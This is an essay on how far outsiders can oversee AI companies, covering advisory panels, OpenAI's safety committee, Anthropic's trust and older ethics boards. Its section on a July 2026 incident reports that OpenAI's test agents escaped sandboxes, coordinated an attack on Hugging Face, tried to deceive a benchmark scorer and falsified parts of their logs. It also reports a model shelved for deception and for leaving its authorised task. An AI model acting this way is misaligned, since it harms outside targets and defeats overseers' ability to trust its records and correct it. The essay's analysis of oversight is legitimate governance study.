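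The table shows what access each panel is documented to have. It includes a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing research. For comparison, it also includes two bodies that are not advisory panels: the board committee and a METR team that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026.

| Body | What is public about its access | Deepest documented level |
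|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | The announcement lists tasks but no access | None specified there |
| OpenAI's outside consultants, 2024 | Two names and a general promise to consult experts | None specified at the time |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Regular meetings and consultation on unfinished features | Briefings, with some chance to ask questions |
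| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | Apparently nothing | Unknown |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence | A member mentions confidentiality requirements | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings by management and more data on request | Answers to its own questions |
| METR's investigators, August 2026 | Test transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages | Raw records |

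A company may show its advisers more than it advertises, but a reader has no basis for assuming that it does.

### Why advisers seldom get further

Management normally sets the agenda, and advisers cannot ask for the file on a problem they have never heard of. Even directors may face this. Before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had already escaped from sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments companies use for risky tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the escapes.

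Confidentiality makes it harder for advisers to check what management does present. A scientist who doubts a result would ordinarily show it to a colleague who knows the subject better. An adviser who has promised to keep the material secret needs the company's permission to do that, so the company's own staff may be the only specialists she can consult.

Those staff also have a reason to hesitate before telling an outsider more than the agenda calls for, because they could be accused of mishandling sensitive information. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it dismissed, of passing on such information without following the proper procedures, including to an outside review group. The three replied that they had acted within their remit.

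Advisers also lack time. The METR investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) used transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words. Reading that many would take a person some 50 hours, so an adviser who attends four one-day meetings a year would not finish even one transcript of that length.

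Staff and computers could do some of the reading, but few panels seem to have either. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. If that committee has no analysts of its own, an advisory panel without its formal powers probably has none either.

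Each of these limits makes the others worse. A panel without analysts has to rely on summaries written by management, and its members cannot show them to anyone who might notice what is missing.

### The mathematicians' alternative

In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Days later, on 11 September, 27 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter objecting to AI companies' use of open problems to measure their models, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. Later that month, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and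 Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and chose the remaining members themselves, according to AGMAI's website.

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, OpenAI claimed that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the results.

The nine members of AGMAI are unpaid and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, hosts the group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). The institute also provides technical, legal and communications help. Martin Hairer, a member, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that only members take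 part in the group's conversations. He added that they had signed nothing restricting what they say in public or whose advice they seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Members can also give OpenAI unsolicited advice.

OpenAI's math and AI advisory group covers the review and release of new results, professional standards in mathematics, and the use of OpenAI's tools in research and teaching, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026). El Comercio reports that the group will not advise on the pace of OpenAI's internal progress. It is not a safety body, and nobody has asked its members to judge whether a model is dangerous.

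The comparison is still useful because the members soon used their freedom. Eight days after the announcement, they published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Before giving any advice on releasing results, they asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians cannot use. OpenAI, whose request had led to the group's creation, was running such tests. A company might have preferred to receive this criticism privately, but these terms gave it no way to require that.

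The terms are less clear about what members can see. Hairer's mention of confidentiality suggests that they receive some unpublished information, but neither his post nor the group's website specifies what. A panel can be independent and free to publish whatever it likes, but have little inside information to publish.

Hairer acknowledged that companies can ignore the group and will try to use its statements in their publicity. Jerome Buzzi objected in a comment under the post that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. Hairer joined in part because he worried that a flat refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out of touch, and because he thought they could hardly complain about bad practice after declining to explain good practice.

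### What a briefing would have missed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although each agent was supposed to work alone.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack followed within days. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only a week later, after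 Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Suppose an advisory panel had met on 6 July. An honest manager could have reported that some agents had crashed a server and that engineers had fixed it. A panel member might have asked whether anything similar had happened before, and someone who knew about the message board might have mentioned it. She would not have heard that the board was dangerous, because the people briefing her did not know it was.

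A panel that met in late July would have heard a much more alarming account, but the explanation could still have been wrong. OpenAI was then saying that agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues later concluded from the records that the agents' main purpose seemed to be to learn how the benchmark, ExploitGym, automatically scored attempts. The difference matters for prevention because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. An agent given one of these tasks could pass only by deceiving the scorer, however securely the solutions were stored.

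The records also showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but treated it as useful to the other agents. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

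Agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which casts doubt on logs in general. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about getting past a check by the automatic scorer, not about human readers. The scorer did not actually make that check. But staff who prepare a briefing from such logs could unknowingly pass on false information.

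### How the investigators worked

The investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two visits in August, bringing the total to six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. As usual, METR took no fee.

OpenAI assembled the investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could learn much more from it about agents that attacked than about those that only used the message board. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the main board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents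 in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, though some transcripts had gaps. An advisory panel that sees only slides cannot check in this way how complete its evidence is.

OpenAI also controlled other parts of the review. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of the company's own investigation. The team could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data and could not search for it themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the public report to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had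 more than 100. The investigators wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

The three investigators could not read everything. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. They caught several ordinary errors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators themselves thought, until their last visit, that the name of a leading agent referred to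 a phase of a project.

The team called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigation. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators get. Both views are reasonable. Six days with the records were enough to correct the apparent motive for the attack and to measure the cooperation. But the agreement did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which are probably the questions a safety panel would most have wanted answered.

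### When shallow access is enough

Advisers can give much useful advice without reviewing records. A former intelligence officer can draw on what she knows about other states to explain which of them might try to steal a model and how patient they are likely to be. A psychologist can tell a company that a message to parents is needlessly frightening after reading only the message. Reading thousands of test transcripts would add little to either opinion and would leave these advisers less time for the questions on which they are expert.

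There are also good reasons to limit access. Logs of an intrusion may expose weaknesses that engineers have not yet fixed, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model is another possible target for spies. A company could reasonably give its records to a few evaluators with secure equipment and let a panel question them about their findings. OpenAI moved towards giving evaluators such access in November 2026, when it promised them checkpoints, source code and training data in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones found that the terms still let OpenAI restrict what some evaluators could see and whom they could interview.

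An adviser can also learn more from a good question than from a large archive. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check agents' chains of thought "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If an adviser had asked in June which cyber evaluations were running without these monitors, a truthful answer would have been enough to justify a warning. She would have needed some technical knowledge to think of the question and a staff member who knew the answer and felt free to give it, but she would not have needed any logs.

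The defence is weaker when advisers have to judge a fact about a particular model, such as whether its safeguards work. The mathematicians' recommendations illustrate both cases. The group drew on more than 600 survey replies to propose that companies cite earlier work, deposit papers in repositories that no AI company controls, and pay for the effort of understanding the proofs. Experienced mathematicians could write these proposals without seeing OpenAI's files. The group also asked any company that releases many results at once to disclose how many problems of similar difficulty its models had failed to solve. A hundred solutions are far more impressive from 120 attempts than from 10,000, and only the company's records contain the number of attempts.

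## Which outsiders can actually stop a release?

An adviser who learns something alarming still needs someone with the power to act on it. In an AI company, executives and directors have that power, as does, less directly, whoever chooses the directors. Some directors are outsiders in the ordinary sense, because they have other jobs and do not report to the chief executive. They differ from advisers in their legal position, though an adviser may well know more about the danger.

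### What the law gives directors and advisers

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware companies, so Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law sets the basic rules on who runs them. Under subsection (a), the board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Subsection (c) allows the board to delegate most of its powers to a committee, but only directors can be members. A few matters, such as recommending a merger to shareholders, stay with the full board.

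Subsection (e) gives legal protection to directors who rely in good faith on an expert's opinion, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A board therefore gains some legal protection when it accepts a respected panel's reassurance, but the subsection does not require it to accept the panel's warning.

Ignoring a warning can still expose a company's directors to a lawsuit. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. An adviser's written warning about a model could become evidence in a similar case. But by then the model would already be in use, and the adviser would have no say in whether anyone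 sued.

An adviser has only the rights in her contract, which might cover her fee, her access to documents and her freedom to publish a dissent. The contract could also give her a binding veto over a release, but no advisory panel at Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known to have one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave outsiders binding power over one subject, its decisions about individual posts. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside lawyers, journalists and other public figures who review these decisions. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling to remove or restore a post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta only has to consider them and reply in public. A trust that Meta finances pays the board's members, which makes it harder for Meta to punish them for a particular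 ruling.

In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board overruled the company's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. That ruling was binding, and Meta took the video down. The board also made a nonbinding recommendation that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, which Meta refused to do.

Meta risked little by giving its Oversight Board the final word on a few posts, because each ruling concerns one item among billions and Meta can restore a post if the board later changes its mind. A decision to release an AI model may be worth billions of dollars, and a company cannot fully undo a release once people have downloaded the model or used it to cause harm. An AI company copying this arrangement would also need a question as definite as whether a post stays up. "Has this model passed the tests that the company's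 safety framework requires?" would be more manageable than "Is this model safe?", which is far too broad, although the company would still have written the framework. The Oversight Board has no power over the release of Meta's AI models.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee of May 2024 was in no position to overrule management, because Sam Altman helped lead it. After its 90-day review, the group itself recommended a change, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*. In September 2024 OpenAI replaced it with a committee of four directors, none of them executives of the company:

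- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
- Paul Nakasone, the former head of the NSA;
- Nicole Seligman, formerly general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's new committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording did not make clear whether the committee could act alone if the other directors disagreed. The committee also gained the power to approve the risk assessments OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is ready. Quartz reported that the committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1-preview, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, before its launch.

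Rob Joyce, one of OpenAI's outside consultants in 2024, had worked under Nakasone at the NSA. Both men could tell OpenAI how a foreign intelligence service might steal a model, but Nakasone's board seat also gave him the legal power to vote. If management disagreed with Joyce, he could only repeat his advice or resign.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public good as well as profit. Its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, which considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed the terms in September 2026. The table lists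 those most relevant to stopping a release.

| Term agreed in 2025 | What was known in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The committee belongs to the non-profit's board and has a contractual right to approve the business's actions on safety and security | The committee is still there, but the contract is not public |
| It may require safeguards, including a halt to a release | Kolter has testified to two formal requests for delay |
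| On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' profits | The rule is in the company's charter, but the campaigners doubt that OpenAI has followed it |
| The committee's chair sits only on the non-profit's board and may observe meetings of the business's board | Kolter remains chair |
| Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the non-profit's board | Nobody had filled this seat when the campaigners wrote |
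| The business must supply the non-profit with staff and resources free of charge | The agreement is not public, and the committee has no known staff of its own |

The committee belongs to the non-profit, but the business that owns, develops and releases the models is a separate corporation. Under Section 141, a committee of the non-profit's board can exercise only the non-profit's powers, so its right to approve the business's actions comes from a contract. If the business ignored the committee, the non-profit could also replace the business's directors, and the attorneys general could step in. An ordinary adviser has neither this contractual right nor anyone with these powers to back her.

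The committee gained a fifth known member in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US government on technology. Raj (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. He can follow its discussions but can stop something only by acting through the committee or the non-profit. His appointment appears to fill the seat that OpenAI had promised the attorneys general.

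In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, though he warned that these were subjective estimates. He added that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

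He did not mention any matters from which he recuses himself because of another interest, though these would be useful to know. If the committee discussed government tests of an OpenAI model, for instance, his work for the government might create a conflict of interest. Recusal would resolve the conflict, but the committee would lose its most experienced alignment researcher for a discussion in which it might need him most.

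### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the outsiders with the most power at the company, but they are a step further from the release decision. The trust owns a single Class T share, which brings it no profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the plan is for five trustees who are independent of the company and know fields such as national security, social enterprise and AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust.

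Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This protects them from shareholders who might want a more compliant trust, but it also means that nobody outside the trust can easily correct a poor choice. There may be further rules, because neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public as of 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The voting agreement might have limited whom the trustees could choose as directors.

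At that point the board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The vacancy left the board with six directors, only half of them chosen by the trust, and loops notes that the chief executive normally breaks a tie. If the trust's directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they left it empty for at least four months.

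Even with a full board, the trustees cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed, and a board majority would then have to overrule management. That could take weeks, and the trustees might learn of a release only days beforehand. A threat to replace directors could work faster if the directors believed it.

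The trust has something closer to a veto in one situation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the trust's approval when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with other developers. This gives the trustees a say over the model itself, but Anthropic wrote the policy and can revise it.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has revealed more about who could overrule whom. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and had published a revised prospectus by early November. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Public investors will have the remaining 49.9 per cent, so an investor who thought Anthropic too cautious could buy many shares without gaining control of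 the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Under the certificate that loops examined three weeks earlier, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. He presumed that the unpublished trust agreement offered another way to dissolve the trust.

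If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is much better protected against Wall Street than against Anthropic's own leaders, who would be the ones pressing for a release that the trust opposed. The leaders would still need the employees' support, and employees who had joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety might refuse to give it. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, though he expects it to run the company once enough of the founders have left.

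The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. It is unclear whether the committee can halt a release by itself, and there seems to be no public record of it trying. The board's nominations and governance committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Stock-exchange rules would ordinarily exclude an executive from that role, but because the trust controls the majority of the board, Anthropic qualifies for an exemption meant for companies with a dominant owner.

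Richard Fontaine has had both an advisory role and formal authority at Anthropic. He was already a trustee, with a vote on who sat on the board that oversees management, when the company put him on its national-security advisory council in August 2025. On the council, he could advise on government work, but management was free to ignore his advice. It is unclear whether he still holds both seats.

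A trustee who also sits on the council works with the company's staff and may hear of a problem before the board reports it. But the council exists partly to help Anthropic win and deepen government partnerships, while part of the trust's purpose is to keep commercial success from overriding the company's mission. A trustee who had spent months helping develop a military application might find it harder to support directors who wanted to withdraw the model behind it. Trustees are also supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so the company should at least disclose whether it pays council members.

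### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do longer tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was also more deceptive in internal tests.

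OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed who made the decision. Its safety staff explained the decision publicly, and the published accounts do not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. Management most likely made it, since the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders make the final decision on the internal safety group's recommendations. The committee may have been involved privately, but nobody has shown that it was.

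Jackson gave OpenAI credit for cancelling the release despite the harm to its business. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He found it implausible that OpenAI had cancelled the release for publicity, because investors had been reacting badly to reports of unsafe models. But he objected that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model should not be the one to judge whether it is safe. A careful company may also lose customers to a careless one, so he wanted governments to have the power to assess models and decide on their release.

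The best evidence that the committee has used its own power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk case in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback, in addition to the hold-ups caused by its requests for information. Not For Private Gain treats this as compliance with the term on halting releases, but notes that the public does not know when the delays happened or why.

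Kolter gave sworn evidence of two delays, but there is no publicly known case in which the committee blocked a release outright. A delay of a few weeks may still be enough to repair a safeguard, and staff may fix problems earlier because the committee can halt a release. By Kolter's account, management agreed each time, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee insisted and the chief executive refused.

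In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign. Within days Altman was back, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not use it without risking the company. A committee that wanted to stop a valuable model against the wishes of both staff and investors might face the same difficulty, whatever powers its contract gave it.

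Stopping a release would also leave some dangers in place. OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it shelved. Work on a model can also be risky before its release, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. The committee's remit covers safety practices in development as well as deployment, so in principle it could have intervened before the attack if someone had told it what was happening.

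### Doubts about the committee, and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly doubt that the non-profit's directors are separate enough from the business they oversee. Before Christiano arrived, nine of the ten directors also sat on the board of the business. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is one, because Poe, the chatbot service run by his company Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. Quora benefits from OpenAI's new models and D'Angelo has had a vote on whether to delay them, though this does not mean that he has ever voted to release one for Quora's sake.

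The agreement tries to address such conflicts by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. But OpenAI has not explained publicly which matters count. A launch date, for example, affects both safety and revenue, and directors must set aside shareholders' profits only if they treat it as a safety question. The same definition determines what the committee has a right to approve. Without seeing the contract, an outsider cannot tell whether that right covers every major release, a change to a safeguard, or a deal such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon.

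OpenAI had not updated its own procedures to reflect the committee's powers either. When the campaigners wrote, the company had last revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the document omitted the committee's new right to require safeguards or stop a deployment. OpenAI had promised a revision in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

According to Quartz, Toner has said that Altman misled the board more than once about OpenAI's safety procedures. If she is right, it is a serious weakness that the committee relies on briefings from executives and has no staff of its own to check them.

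OpenAI does not appear to have answered these criticisms one by one, but it has partly responded through its directors and its actions. Kolter's testimony is the strongest part of that response. The company has also said that the committee will oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and it has since given a committee seat to Christiano, who openly doubts that the industry is managing its risks. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the issues, though this was a first impression because he had only just joined.

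Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less reassuring testimony in the same case. Asked whether the non-profit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grant-making organisation. The campaigners took this to mean that the non-profit's leaders do not see oversight as its job. They may be reading too much into an answer about research staff, but Taylor did not mention oversight, the one function that would let the non-profit stop a release.

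Christiano proposed that the public judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI could meet that standard for the committee fairly easily by publishing the contract and the dates and reasons for the two delays, with sensitive details removed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include much of this in its first annual report on its mission. The group also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive the company's stock-market listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027 or sooner. The contract is between two corporations whose boards have mostly the same members, so if those directors agreed to weaken it, the attorneys general would probably be the only ones able to object.

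## What happened when companies and their advisers disagreed?

When a company rejects its advisers' recommendation, the advisers can let the matter drop, criticise the decision in public or resign. Three older panels, at Google, the police-equipment maker Axon and DeepMind Health, have closed or lost most of their members, so outsiders can trace their full histories. Axon and DeepMind Health changed products on their panels' advice, but neither panel could make its company keep to a course of action permanently. Google closed its panel within days, apparently before the members had met.

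### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, presented the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) as an addition to the internal procedures for applying Google's AI Principles, an ethical charter from the previous year. The council would consider subjects including facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019). ETCentric's *Google Establishes Advisory Panel to Examine AI Fairness* (2019) reported that the members would meet four times that year, starting in April.

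Google chose eight people with very different backgrounds, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, and Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, were controversial appointments.

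Acquisti resigned on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right place for him to do this work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that day that almost a thousand people had signed, though some were academics or worked elsewhere in the industry. HealthExec (2019) later reported that about 2,300 Google employees had signed. Gibbens's appointment revived a separate argument about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

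On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the whole council, though the employees had asked it to remove only one member. It added a note to Walker's post saying that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Joanna Bryson, another member, did not think the council was just for show and thought it made sense to include a range of political views, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. She may have been right about Google's intentions, but the dispute does not show how Google would have treated the council's advice, because it was between the company and its staff over who should give that advice.

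### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun weapons, body cameras and software for the police. When it founded its AI Ethics Board, Axon named eight members from fields including computer science, civil liberties and policing. They included a sheriff, a serving police chief and Miles Brundage, later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Axon planned for the board to meet twice a year and promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work.

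In its first report, in 2019, Axon's advisory board said that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. Chief executive Rick Smith said that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns" and also mentioned its technical limits, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The digital-rights group EFF (2025) points out that Axon called the decision a pause and kept researching the technology.

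Axon also took the board's advice on cameras that read licence plates. It announced the cameras 12 months before it expected to supply them, so that the board and civil-liberties groups could help write the rules for their use. The board wanted police agencies to own the data and nobody to sell it. Axon agreed. This was probably a small concession, because Axon already let agencies control the digital evidence they stored with it.

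In the spring of 2022, the board considered Axon's proposal for a small pilot program using a drone that carried a Taser. Police would use the drone only when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the program. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they specified the controls a responsible program would need. They had also started on a public report.

On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to AI-powered surveillance cameras. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop him. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the members before going public, as the board's operating principles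 required.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. They gave their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, which they expected to do the most harm to communities of colour and others that are already overpoliced. They saw no realistic chance that the drones would stop mass shootings, and thought the idea would distract people from better solutions. They also objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, and many felt it was "trading on the tragedy" of the two shootings. They had accepted from the start that their role was only advisory, and had not resigned when Axon rejected their advice before.

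Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) puts the board's membership at 13, but most accounts put it at 12, which matches the number of votes cast. If 12 is right and the membership had not changed since the vote, at least one of the nine who resigned over this announcement had supported the Taser drone pilot.

Smith had argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. By September 2023, however, it had bought a company that makes drones for the military, The Markup reported.

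Axon later returned to face recognition as well. On 2 December 2025, the Edmonton Police Service announced a trial of Axon body cameras that could recognise faces, in *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*. Up to 50 officers in the Canadian city would wear them that month, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. The software compared passers-by with a list of 6,341 people whom the police had already flagged.

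Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research," not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Friedman told the AP that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The board's 2019 advice rested partly on the technology's poor reliability, so better technology could have justified reconsidering it. But Friedman had left the board and could press for evidence that the technology had improved only through the newspapers.

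### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded its health business in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers at the same time. Critical coverage of the patient data scandal began two months later, in April, although some later press reports describe the panel as a response to the scandal.

The scandal concerned Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to acute kidney injury (sudden kidney damage). To test it, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in late 2015. The app did not use AI, but many people disliked the idea of a Google company holding their medical records.

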